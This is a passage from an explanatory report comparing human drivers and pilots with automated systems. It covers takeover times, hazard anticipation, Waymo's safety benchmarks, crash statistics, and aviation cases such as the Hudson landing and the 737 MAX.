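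Liang and colleagues propose an inverted-U relation between the time budget and the outcome of a takeover. If the budget is much shorter than the driver needs, the driver overreacts or crashes. As the budget grows, the driver has time to understand the situation and the outcome improves. Beyond some point, the outcome slowly gets worse, because drivers find the early request inefficient or mistake it for a false alarm. The best budget is longer for drivers who need more time, so Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the budget to match.

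The evidence for the rising side of this curve is good. In one simulator experiment, Wan and Wu tried six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, and the probability of a crash levelled off near zero above 10 seconds. The falling side is less certain. Liang and colleagues have not yet fitted the curve to data, and their "outcome" combines safety with comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to stay high when the budget is too long, so the decline mostly reflects how drivers feel about the takeover. Findings on those feelings also differ, since older people in another experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15. A long budget would become dangerous if drivers learned to ignore early requests. That is a reasonable worry, but these experiments do not settle it.

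A car can give its driver a long time to take over only if it detects its own limit early. It may be able to warn minutes ahead that the motorway will end, but it can't warn of a broken-down van until its sensors detect the van. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and cars that warn one another, rather than new kinds of alarm.

### Quick takeovers and safe ones

A short takeover time can be a sign of a poor takeover. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under time pressure or mental strain responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how hard the car braked, how far it strayed from the middle of its lane, and how close it came to a collision. They commonly measure that closeness by the minimum time to collision, the shortest time that would have remained before impact if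 both vehicles had kept their speeds.

No single measure is enough to judge the quality of a takeover. A driver who brakes abruptly may keep a comfortable distance from a van ahead but alarm passengers and the driver behind. Researchers have studied quality much less than speed. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator papers. All of them reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and only eight reported crashes.

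Nobody crashed in four of those eight papers. In the other four, crash rates ranged up to 60%, depending on how much time drivers had, what else they were doing and where they were looking. Three of these four found that drivers with harder secondary tasks took longer to respond and crashed more often. In the fourth, Zeeb and colleagues grouped drivers by how much they watched the road. Drivers they classed as high-risk crashed in 45.0% of cases, against 15.2% for the low-risk group.

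The researchers staged hazards that would usually cause a collision unless the driver acted, so these rates do not predict crashes on real roads. The differences between groups are more useful. In Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, all the drivers faced the same hazard, and those who had watched the road more were about a third as likely to hit it.

### What Level 3 cars require

Drivers of Level 3 cars have had a relatively long time to take over, and the cars have been limited to low speeds. BMW's system, which went on sale in 2024, worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. The driver could read email but had to remain ready to take over. Mercedes-Benz's system, Drive Pilot, worked at up to 95 km/h, and EVMagz, a trade site, reports that drivers had to resume control within 10 seconds of a request. If takeover times followed the lognormal curve above, about one driver in 1,000 would not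 have acted within 10 seconds.

According to the copy on MarkLines, a car-industry information site, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly to a takeover request. The car must also switch off any built-in screen that the driver is using for anything other than driving as soon as it requests a takeover. This second rule would stop a film playing on the dashboard but would not affect a tablet in the driver's hands.

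Few new cars now offer this arrangement. In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reported that BMW would remove the system from its 7 Series that April and that Mercedes-Benz had shelved Drive Pilot. The technology was expensive and worked in few situations. Both companies went back to Level 2. BMW's replacement lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but requires them to keep watching the road.

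Other manufacturers are still working towards Level 3. Ford plans to introduce it in 2027 and General Motors in 2028, according to Dealership Guy's *Eyes-off driving dreams are getting a reality check for several major automakers* (2026). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker has a permit to test its system at up to that speed and may sell it from 2028. Regulation 157 now allows up to 130 km/h, according to *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Slow takeovers would be more dangerous at these higher speeds, because in seven seconds a car covers 117 metres at 60 km/h and 233 metres at 120 km/h.

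### Failures without a warning

The return to Level 2 means drivers have to catch some failures without an alarm. Soares and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. A system limit is a weakness the manufacturer knows about and describes in the manual, such as difficulty with faded lane markings or stationary vehicles. A malfunction is something the designers did not foresee, such as a broken sensor or a software error. The car may give a warning in either case, but sometimes it begins to drift out of its lane without one.

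Most experiments leave out silent failures, in which the car doesn't alert the driver to take over. Of the 36 papers that Soares and colleagues reviewed, 29 used a takeover request in every trial, six never used one, and one used them in some trials. When there is no request, researchers measure takeover time from when the danger becomes visible or the car begins to behave strangely, so it includes the time the driver takes to notice.

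This should make unwarned takeovers slower, and in comparisons within the same study they were slower, by the 0.58 seconds in the table above. Yet across all the studies Zhang and colleagues collected, groups without a request averaged 2.40 seconds, slightly faster than the 2.75 seconds for groups with one, probably because experiments without a request mostly involved Level 2 cars, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. Both comparisons probably understate how slow unwarned drivers are, because a driver who never notices a silent failure is left out of the average, and people are more likely to miss a failure when no alarm sounds.

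Drivers cope better with failures they have reason to expect. Soares and colleagues describe a simulator experiment in which DeGuzman and colleagues gave one group of drivers a failure caused by a system limit and another group a malfunction. The first group spent more of their time looking at the road and the car's displays before the failure, and they took over sooner. They seem to have known when to pay attention because they knew where the automation was weak.

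### Drivers who can see the hazard first

DeGuzman and colleagues' experiment is unusual because it gave drivers something to anticipate. Most takeover experiments put people in front of a screen or a game, sound an alarm and time the response, so they measure the delay that anticipation would have to make up for. A driver who needs 2.72 seconds is about 2.4 seconds slower than the 0.35 seconds that Regulation 157 allows an automated car. The gap is 1.8 seconds in an urgent situation, using the model's estimate of 2.15 seconds, and more than 6.5 seconds for the slowest 1% in the lognormal example. But a driver's slow response to an alarm after looking up from a game doesn't show that the same driver would have missed the van while watching the road.

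Zhang and colleagues widened this gap in the evidence by excluding 16 records in which drivers received more than one signal to take over at different moments, such as a visible hazard followed by a request. Nobody could tell which signal the drivers had responded to, so excluding these records was sensible for measuring takeover time, but it also removed the experiments in which a driver could have acted before the request.

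In a 2018 experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, drivers could see an obstacle three seconds before the car asked them to take over, which was barely enough time to act before the request. A driver who spotted the obstacle at once and then needed the average 2.72 seconds to take over would have done so 0.28 seconds before the request. Spotting it half a second late would have delayed the takeover until after the request.

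The meta-analysis comes closest to testing foresight when it compares requests that drivers could anticipate with requests that surprised them. Drivers acted 0.54 seconds sooner when they could anticipate the request. However, this figure comes from five or fewer studies. In some of them, the requests came at regular intervals, so drivers could learn the schedule without looking at the road. In others, the traffic or the weather gave the cue. In both cases the researchers timed drivers from the request, so the result shows that drivers respond faster to an alarm they expect, but not how often they would have recognised the hazard and acted without one.

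## What experienced drivers foresee, and how automated drivers compare

Researchers at the University of Toronto have studied what people recognise without an alarm when they drive an ordinary car themselves. *Defining, Investigating and Supporting Anticipatory Driving* (Stahl, 2015) describes anticipation as a two-step skill. A driver notices cues that belong to a familiar traffic pattern, then works out what other road users will probably do. Neither step is directly visible, so Stahl looked for drivers who slowed down, sped up or changed lane before a conflict began.

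### A car closing on a slow truck

One scenario in this research is a car closing on a slow truck. In *The Influence of Visual-Manual Distractions on Anticipatory Driving*, He and Donmez had participants drive at 97 km/h in the left lane of a simulated highway and come up behind a truck and a car in the right lane.

| Time relative to the turn signal | What happens in the right lane | What the participant can conclude |
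|---|---|---|
| Before −11 s | The truck and the car behind it both travel at 72 km/h | The car's driver seems content to follow |
| About −11 s | The truck slows to 65 km/h and the car speeds up to 76 km/h | The gap between them is shrinking by about 3 metres a second |
| −11 s to 0 | The gap keeps shrinking while the participant gains on the car by nearly 6 metres a second | The car must soon brake or change lane, and a lane change would put it just ahead |
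| 0 | The car signals left | It is about to change lane |
| +2 s | The car pulls out and accelerates to 80 km/h | Anyone still approaching at 97 km/h has to brake |

The researchers treat the turn signal as the moment when the lane change becomes unmistakable, because until then the other driver might brake instead. A participant who recognizes the pattern as soon as the gap starts to shrink has a lead of about 11 seconds. By comparison, Regulation 157's model driver reaches full braking one second later than an automated car. But 11 seconds is the most anyone could gain, and the experiment recorded only whether drivers acted before the signal, not how long before. A car's sensors can also measure a shrinking gap.

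Three raters, who did not know how experienced each driver was, watched recordings of the participants' eyes and feet. They counted an early action only if the driver had first looked at a cue, which ruled out some accidental changes of speed. Slowing down and speeding up both counted, since a driver can avoid the conflict by dropping back or getting past before the other car changes lanes. An early action is therefore evidence that the driver foresaw the lane change, but not that the driver chose the safer response.

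### Experience, gaze and distraction

In the first experiment, published in 2014, Stahl, Donmez and Jamieson tested 30 drivers in three experience groups on five scenarios, and the experienced drivers acted early more often. In a later study, He and Donmez tested 16 experienced drivers and 16 novices on four scenarios from this line of work. The experienced drivers had held a full licence for at least eight years and driven more than 20,000 km in the past year. Half of each group also had a word-search task on a touchscreen beside the dashboard, which they could start whenever they liked and earned a little money for doing.

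Experienced drivers had 2.29 times the odds of acting early that novices had (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.56), so the true difference could be small or very large. If novices acted early in 40% of drives, experienced drivers would do so in about 60%. The touchscreen task halved the odds of acting early (interval 0.25 to 0.99), and He and Donmez found no sign that experience protected drivers from this. On these estimates, an experienced driver with the touchscreen task is about as likely to act early as a novice without it.

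Experienced drivers looked at the cues sooner than novices did, and 1.46 times as often. The touchscreen task made people look at the cues 23% less often. Experienced drivers glanced at the touchscreen more often than novices did, but they kept the glances short. Novices had about six times the odds of looking at it for more than two seconds at a time, although that estimate is very imprecise.

It also mattered which part of the road people watched. In He and Donmez's statistical model, the odds of acting early were 7% higher for drivers whose average look at the road was a second longer, and about 16% higher for drivers whose average glance at a cue was a tenth of a second longer. These are only correlations, and a driver who has already guessed what is coming may look at the cue longer to confirm it.

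Stahl's second experiment is better evidence that noticing cues helps, because it changed what drivers noticed. One display in the car drew attention to the relevant cues, and another also helped drivers interpret them. Both displays improved anticipation by similar amounts, for novices and experienced drivers alike, although Stahl had expected the second to help novices more because they would have trouble understanding the traffic. Novices may often have understood the pattern once they noticed it. If so, experience partly teaches drivers where to look, which matters less for a machine with cameras on every side.

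The groups differed in age as well as experience, with average ages of 32 and 24 in He and Donmez's study, so experience may not explain the whole difference. A bigger limitation is that the event suggested by the cues always happened, as in the Cologne cut-ins. The experiments therefore show that experienced drivers act on early signs more often, but not that they are better at telling when the suggested event won't happen. The scoring also gave no credit to drivers who foresaw the lane change and sensibly waited.

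### Hazard-perception tests

Licensing authorities test a similar skill with film clips. Learner drivers in Britain have had to take such a test since 2002. They watch traffic from a driver's viewpoint and click when they see a hazard developing, and they score more for clicking earlier.

A test of this kind measures foresight only if its hazards can be anticipated. As He and Donmez point out, early research versions timed people's reactions to hazards that appeared suddenly, without warning. Later studies gave drivers some forewarning, such as a parked van that might hide a child or a car that might pull out of a side road. Several of these found that experienced drivers anticipated such hazards more often than novices did.

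Eye movements alone distinguish experienced drivers from novices less reliably. When Huestegge and colleagues showed people still photographs of traffic, experience made no difference to how soon they first looked at a potential hazard. Falkmer and Gregersen recorded eye movements on real roads and found that inexperienced drivers looked at potential hazards more often than experienced drivers did. A novice can look straight at a waiting car without realising that it is about to move.

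Scores predict crashes, but only modestly. In 2015, Horswill, Hill and Wetton reported that drivers who failed the test used in Queensland, Australia, were 25% more likely to crash in the following year than drivers who passed, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. A difference that size is useful to an authority that licenses many thousands of people, but it is little help in judging whether one driver would make a good supervisor.

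### An attentive human as a benchmark

Comparing automated cars with people requires choosing which people to use. Some of the drivers in crash records were drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, and a machine can drive more safely than they did without foreseeing anything. Waymo first simulated its Waymo Driver software in reconstructions of real crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash or made it less severe, except when another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Waymo (2022) then introduced a harder benchmark called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON simulates a driver who is sober, awake and always looking towards the danger, which no real person manages all the time.

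*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how NIEON's response time depends on the situation. In simplified form,

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

where the ramp-up time is how long the situation takes to develop from the first sign of trouble to plain danger. NIEON responds quickly to a sudden swerve and more slowly to a gradual drift, as people do. Waymo fitted the formula to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Lowering *a* makes NIEON respond like a faster portion of the population, so Waymo can choose how demanding the benchmark is.

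Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) published the newest comparison, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They used 16 conflicts from fatal crashes over a ten-year period in Chandler, and replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden action with the Waymo Driver. They then ran the same conflicts with NIEON.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
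|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

Preventing two more collisions out of 16 could easily be chance. The Waymo Driver's advantage is clearer for injury risk. It left 7% of the original risk, compared with NIEON's 16%, and did not leave more risk than NIEON in any conflict. Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and it covers one suburban area, but it supports the view that the machine reacts and evades better than an attentive person.

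The comparison doesn't test human foresight. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and NIEON covers only the second. Until the conflict begins, NIEON behaves as the automated car does. If the Waymo Driver approaches a junction at 60 km/h, so does NIEON, even if a careful person would have approached at 45. The method also leaves out the Waymo Driver's foresight, because there is nothing to compare when the car avoids a conflict altogether.

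### A crash outside a school

A crash in January 2026 turned this technical limit into a public dispute. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by US crash investigators, describes a Waymo car driving at 17 mph past a Santa Monica school at about 8:30 a.m. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries.

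Waymo said that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Using a computer model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that models of this kind start too late. He argues that a careful driver outside a school at drop-off time expects children to run out and slows down before seeing one.

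Waymo's own figures give a rough idea of how much slowing down would have helped. Suppose the human and the machine brake equally hard and differ only in when they start. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so in suitable units the Waymo car used 17² − 6² = 253 units of road for braking. The simulated human used only 17² − 14² = 93 and covered the other 160 before starting to brake. At a lower speed *v*, the human covers proportionally less road during that delay and stops before reaching the girl if

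v² + (160 ÷ 17) × v ≤ 253

which holds up to about 12 mph. So a person driving at just under 12 mph would have stopped in time despite the slower reaction. The Waymo car would have stopped from anything below about 16 mph. The result doesn't depend on how hard the brakes work, but it assumes that the girl comes into view at the same distance in each case.

This supports Koopman's point that speed before the conflict can matter more than reaction time. It doesn't show that people would have driven at 12 mph, because neither Koopman nor Waymo measured how fast attentive drivers pass that school in the morning. The car was already 8 mph below the speed limit, although it had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. A 15 mph zone had ended about 12 metres before the crash site. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after the crash and, Axios reports,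 planned to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school zone.

### A reference driver that can plan ahead

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON called ReD, for Reference Driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The model repeatedly predicts several ways another vehicle might move and gives more weight to those that obey the rules of the road. It then checks how well its current plan suits those predictions. The worse the plan suits them, the faster a quantity called surprise builds up, and when surprise passes a threshold the model chooses a new plan.

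In one simulation, the car ahead brakes hard and the model responds in 1.4 seconds. It takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 seconds to move its simulated foot to the brake.

Schumann and colleagues also compared the model with people in a simulator at a junction where another car turned into their path without giving way. People often crashed, and so did the model. When the researchers removed the model's assumption that other drivers obey the rules, it braked sooner and avoided nearly every crash, but it became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. Expecting others to follow the rules helps people drive without braking for everyone, but it also makes them slow to recognise a driver who breaks them. Experience could therefore delay foresight in unusual situations, even though it improves foresight in familiar ones.

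NIEON models when a person reacts, while ReD also models which manoeuvre the person chooses and how the plan changes as the situation develops. Waymo adds that ReD can represent proactive avoidance, in which a competent driver foresees a risk and never enters the conflict. ReD could produce this behaviour because it gives more weight to plans that keep a safety margin and to actions that provide more information, which matters when something blocks the view. A driver with those preferences might slow down beside a line of stopped cars.

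The main tests against human data do not show that ReD anticipates as people do. They used three sudden conflicts: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming car crosses the centre line, and a car fails to give way. Removing ReD's preference for information made little difference in these tests because there was hardly any useful information to find. Waymo uses ReD to assess its cars, but the announcement doesn't give the cars' results. To compare foresight, Waymo could start ReD and the Waymo Driver a block before the Santa Monica school, let each choose its own speed, and see which slows down first.

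### Tests of AI models on hazards

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six recent research driving models that build on AI trained on far more than driving. Four build on models that process images and language, and two on models that generate video. The researchers took real driving scenes and inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car so that the vehicle would hit it in half a second to two seconds. They then compared each model's planned path with and without the object.

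The models reacted weakly to the inserted object. For four of the six, it never raised the share of safe plans by more than six percentage points. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. The written reasoning of the two Alpamayo models often mentioned the pedestrian while the planned path continued towards the collision.

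This is mainly a test of reaction, because two of the three objects are already standing in the vehicle's path. The crossing pedestrian requires a little foresight, since the model has to predict where someone walking at 1.4 metres a second will be up to two seconds later. On scenes like those in their training data, both Alpamayo models improved by about 35 percentage points for a pedestrian due to cross in two seconds, at least roughly as much as for a standing one. So they seem able to project simple movement over a short time. Three of the other models receive only a single image from the front camera, so they cannot detect movement.

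The weakness may be easy to correct. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one model, ReCogDrive, further on edited scenes, and it learned to brake hard, even for new kinds of object and in unedited scenes. Ordinary driving data contain few emergencies, which would explain why the models had not learned this before. They did not test any commercial robotaxi's software, so the poor scores are not evidence about Waymo's cars. The test also has no human drivers for comparison, and no scene in which a truck or a school gives a reason to slow down before the hazard appears.

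### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Crash records cover all driving, including conflicts that a car avoids by slowing down early. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American safety institute IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. That rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

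The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, based on few crashes. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a human driver. Its researchers also had to judge from short descriptions which crashes a person would have reported.

Waymo's own analysis covers more driving. *From the road* (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer with any reported injury, over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. Waymo has since extended the analysis to 270 million miles.

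If people anticipate better than the cars on the roads where Waymo operates, these figures show that the advantage is too small to make up for everything else the average driver does worse. But we can't tell from them who anticipates better, because the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. IIHS found the largest reduction, 85%, in single-vehicle crashes, where there is usually no other driver to anticipate. A fleet could achieve crash rates this low with less foresight than an alert, experienced driver, just by monitoring the road constantly.

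## What pilots and air traffic controllers foresee

If human anticipation can make up for slow responses anywhere, it should do so in aviation. Two airliners may be on converging courses ten minutes before they would meet, and a crew can discuss a storm long before reaching it, whereas a conflict on the road usually develops within seconds. Pilots and controllers also train for years.

### Preparing before take-off

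Flight instructors tell students to stay ahead of the aircraft. *Developing Asap (Anticipation Support for Aeronautical Planning)* (Lini, Favier and colleagues, 2011) reviews psychological research on this skill. It draws heavily on the French researcher René Amalberti, who argued that experts avoid complicated situations where they can and prepare responses in advance for those they can't avoid. If the engine fails, a pilot who decided before take-off where to land only has to recognise the failure, and doesn't have to choose a field while the aircraft sinks. Such preparation shortens the pilot's response time, though it doesn't give the pilot more time to respond.

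French fighter pilots depend on anticipation. Deblon, Guengant and colleagues (1990) studied pilots of the Mirage F1CR, a jet that crosses hostile territory at very low altitude, passes over a target at an exact time and returns. In *Advances in Navigation Support Systems Based on Operational Pilot's Heuristics*, the researchers warn that a pilot who has been supervising an automatic system may need several seconds to take back control. At 600 knots and 200 feet (about 60 metres) above the ground, the jet covers more than 900 metres in three seconds.

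Since pilots can hardly make a new plan in those conditions, they do most of their thinking on the ground. They work out the route and timetable and imagine how the mission might vary. In the air, they compare their progress with the plan and correct any differences.

Deblon and colleagues give an example from real observations. A pilot meets an unexpected enemy early in the mission and accelerates. This shortens the current leg, so the pilot has no time for some of the checks and postpones them to the next leg. The pilot also realises that the jet will now arrive too early. Slowing down would be dangerous, so the pilot leaves the planned path to take a longer one.

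In a hypothetical example, a pilot plans to fly a leg of 50 nautical miles at 480 knots, which takes 6 minutes 15 seconds. At 600 knots the leg takes 5 minutes, so the pilot would arrive 75 seconds early and would have to fly another 12.5 nautical miles at that speed to use up the time. The pilot can add those miles gradually if they notice the problem at once, but not if they notice it just before the target.

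Deblon and colleagues spent three years interviewing pilots and observing them in simulators and on a real mission. They described in detail how experts plan, but did not test whether pilots who prepared more flew better. They based their model on a single style of flying because experts sometimes used opposite tactics. They thought people favour the short term and solve problems by considering one or two important factors, so a computer should do the long-range calculations and present the results in a form the pilot can grasp quickly.

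### Projecting a flight path

How far ahead people can usefully predict depends on how quickly their predictions become less accurate. Lini and colleagues describe three time ranges, which they take from an MIT thesis on air traffic controllers. In the very near future, little changes. Further ahead, physical laws still allow a fairly accurate forecast. Beyond that, so many things could happen that uncertainty grows steeply.

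Suppose a controller expects an airliner to fly at 450 knots, but its real speed differs by 5%. The airliner will be 0.75 nautical miles from its expected position after two minutes, 3.75 miles after ten, and 7.5 miles after twenty. Controllers commonly have to keep aircraft at cruising altitude five miles apart, so they can't use a twenty-minute forecast with this error to judge whether two aircraft will come too close. A change in the wind or an unexpected turn would make the forecast worse.

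Acting early allows a smaller correction, though. To move an aircraft five miles to one side by the time it reaches a crossing point 50 miles ahead, a controller has to turn it about 6 degrees. If the controller waits until the crossing point is 10 miles ahead, the turn is about 27 degrees. Waiting gives the controller a better forecast, but the correction is more disruptive and the aircraft is only 80 seconds from the crossing point.

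Experienced controllers seem inclined to act early. In one experiment, controllers looked at pairs of converging aircraft and said whether they would intervene to keep them five miles apart. Experts intervened more often than trainees, and the researchers could reproduce the difference by assuming that experts allowed for a wider range of possible speeds. This may be good judgement, because real aircraft don't hold exactly the expected speed. But some of the pairs would have passed as much as 20 miles apart, so the higher intervention rate doesn't show that experts predict better.

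For pilots, the evidence that experts project further is more direct. In *Representational Momentum in Aviation*, Blaettler, Ferrari and colleagues showed simulated landings to novices and expert pilots. The picture went black, then came back slightly ahead of or behind the point where it had stopped, and the participants had to say which. People who mentally continue a movement tend to remember it as having gone further than it did. In the first experiment, only the expert pilots made this mistake. This suggests that they project the next moment of a landing without trying to, but not that they can foresee events several minutes ahead.

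Expert pilots also know better than novices what a control movement should do. In another experiment, pilots saw a control movement, a cockpit situation and then a changed situation, and judged whether the change was what they expected. Experts were better at detecting changes that didn't fit. A supervisor needs this ability when a fault sets off no alarm, because the first sign may be that the aircraft isn't responding as it should.

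### Where expertise stops helping

Controllers have trouble when several aircraft conflict at once. Any two aircraft on crossing paths can pass in two ways, depending on which goes in front. Five such aircraft make ten pairs, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. Geometry rules some of them out, but a turn that separates one pair can bring another pair together.

*Understanding and overcoming horizontal separation complexity in air traffic control* reports on trainee and experienced controllers who had to separate two to five aircraft flying at the same height. It describes controllers' performance as limited despite their years of training. People can practise projecting one flight path, but the number of combinations of paths grows too fast for practice to keep up.

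A computer can do part of this work for them. *Visualizing complexities* describes a display that marks where flight paths conflict and shows how the conflict zone changes when the user tries out a manoeuvre. In a test with forty students, half of them training as controllers, the display improved performance on complex conflicts. The computer projects the conflict, and the person chooses among the solutions. Lini and colleagues point out that people need the most help when their own picture of the situation is poor, but a system that supplies the whole picture does their anticipating for them.

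Surprise can also impair a pilot's response. PsyPost (2018), a psychology news site, reports an experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues in which airline pilots followed the procedure for recovering from a simulated stall less closely when the stall surprised them. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. Landman's explanation is that a surprised pilot first has to make sense of what is happening, which predictable training scenarios never require. A later PsyPost article describes a master's thesis that tested pilots with expected and unexpected stalls. In the unexpected stall, 38% did not lower the nose and 30.8% wrongly pulled back the throttle after they heard the stall warning.

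*The Influence of Pilot Expertise on Comprehension and Decision-Making* compared 37 expert pilots with 28 novices on descriptions of in-flight problems. The experts made more accurate decisions. Both groups did worse on complex problems than on simple ones, but the experts' advantage stayed about the same. However, deciding about a described problem is easier than recognising one in flight, because whoever wrote the description has already picked out what matters.

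Years of experience are also a poor predictor of how a particular pilot will cope. Jarrett (2015) reports a study by Samuel Vine and colleagues, who asked 16 experienced commercial pilots how demanding they expected a stressful task to be and how well they could cope with it. The answers predicted the pilots' response better than age or years of experience did. The sample is small, however, and Sohn and Lee point out in *Adaptive Expertise in Pilot Situation Awareness* that most research on expertise has used typical, routine tasks, so researchers know less about experts in unusual situations.

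### US Airways Flight 1549

The landing on the Hudson River is the best-known example of human judgement in an emergency nobody had rehearsed. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 took off from LaGuardia airport in New York and flew into a flock of Canada geese. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 3,000 feet. The crew landed on the river, and all 155 people on board survived. The NTSB's accident report gives the times of these events.

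| Time after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 s | The captain takes control |
| 17 s | The captain asks for the checklist for the failure of both engines |
| 1 min | The captain tells air traffic control that they may end up in the Hudson |
| 2 min 14 s | The captain rules out Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
| 2 min 17 s | The captain says that they will land in the Hudson |
| 3 min 32 s | The aircraft touches down on the water |

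Training helped the crew at first. The first officer had just finished a course on the aircraft, so he recognised at once that this failure needed a paper checklist and found the right page. But Airbus had written the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time. The crew completed only about a third of it and never reached the steps for landing on water. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, which were too badly damaged for that to work. The engines' computers could not alert him to the damage, and the NTSB thought it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose it under that pressure.

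The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, departed from the checklist's order by immediately starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail. The crew would not have reached that step by working down the list. The generator kept the electricity on, and with it the computer protections that stop an A320 from stalling. The NTSB concluded that starting it early improved the outcome.

He also avoided committing too early. He told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia "would have been an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". If the aircraft had fallen short, it would have come down in a densely populated city. The river was a worse place to land than a runway, but the aircraft was much more likely to reach it.

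Investigators later used a simulator to test whether he could have reached a runway. The simulator pilots knew what was about to happen and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines lost thrust. They landed in 8 of 15 usable runs: 5 of 7 on one LaGuardia runway, 2 of 6 on another and 1 of 2 at Teterboro. These results made the river landing look unnecessary.

But a real crew could not have turned at once, because they first had to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. In one run, investigators allowed 35 seconds for this before the turn to LaGuardia, and the aircraft did not reach the runway. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board their best chance of survival.

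One failed run is weak evidence, since two of the seven immediate attempts on the same runway also failed. The distances are stronger evidence. An aircraft flying at about 200 knots covers nearly two nautical miles in 35 seconds, and the end of the nearest LaGuardia runway that the NTSB mentions was only 4.5 miles away when the birds struck. A gliding aircraft can't make up that distance later. The immediate turns show what was physically possible for someone who already knew to turn back, but a fair test of human judgement has to include the time it takes to decide.

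The flight computers also helped with the landing. As the aircraft came down to the water, Sullenberger pulled the control stick all the way back, and the computers limited how far the nose rose. He had no early sign that the engines would lose thrust, so the landing is evidence of good contextual judgement and preparation, not of foreseeing the problem well in advance.

The investigators found another unrealistic assumption. Regulators had approved the A320 for landing on water assuming it would descend at about half a degree at touchdown. Pilots tried to match that angle in 12 usable simulator runs, but in 11 of them the angle was between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot managed it, using a special technique. In the actual landing on the Hudson, the angle was 3.4 degrees.

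### The Boeing 737 MAX

A more damaging assumption, about how quickly pilots would respond, contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. When the pilots corrected this with the switches on the control column, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

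Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and begin to correct it within about four seconds. They could then turn off the stabiliser's electric motor, as they would for other causes of a runaway stabiliser. But a US congressional inquiry found in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

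The four-second assumption was easier to meet in Boeing's tests than in flight. The test pilots experienced the stabiliser movement without the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, the same fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and heights. The pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew could not anticipate what it would do.

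On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the captain raised the nose more than twenty times, and MCAS kept pushing it back down. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the crew did turn off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The two crashes killed 346 people. The evening before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They turned off the motor and finished the flight.

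So people could make the right diagnosis, but Boeing's design was safe only if every crew made it quickly. The average response time is the wrong figure for such a decision, for the same reason that a carmaker can't use it to decide how long to give a Level 3 driver. Woltjer (2026) lists both accidents alongside those of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 and Air France Flight 447. Faulty sensor readings set off all four, and each crew had to work out what was wrong while the aircraft was responding to the error or had just handed them control.

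Boeing's changes to MCAS made the pilots' reaction speed less important. The system now compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. A crew that takes ten seconds to understand the problem therefore has a much better chance of surviving it. Regulators also required new training.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

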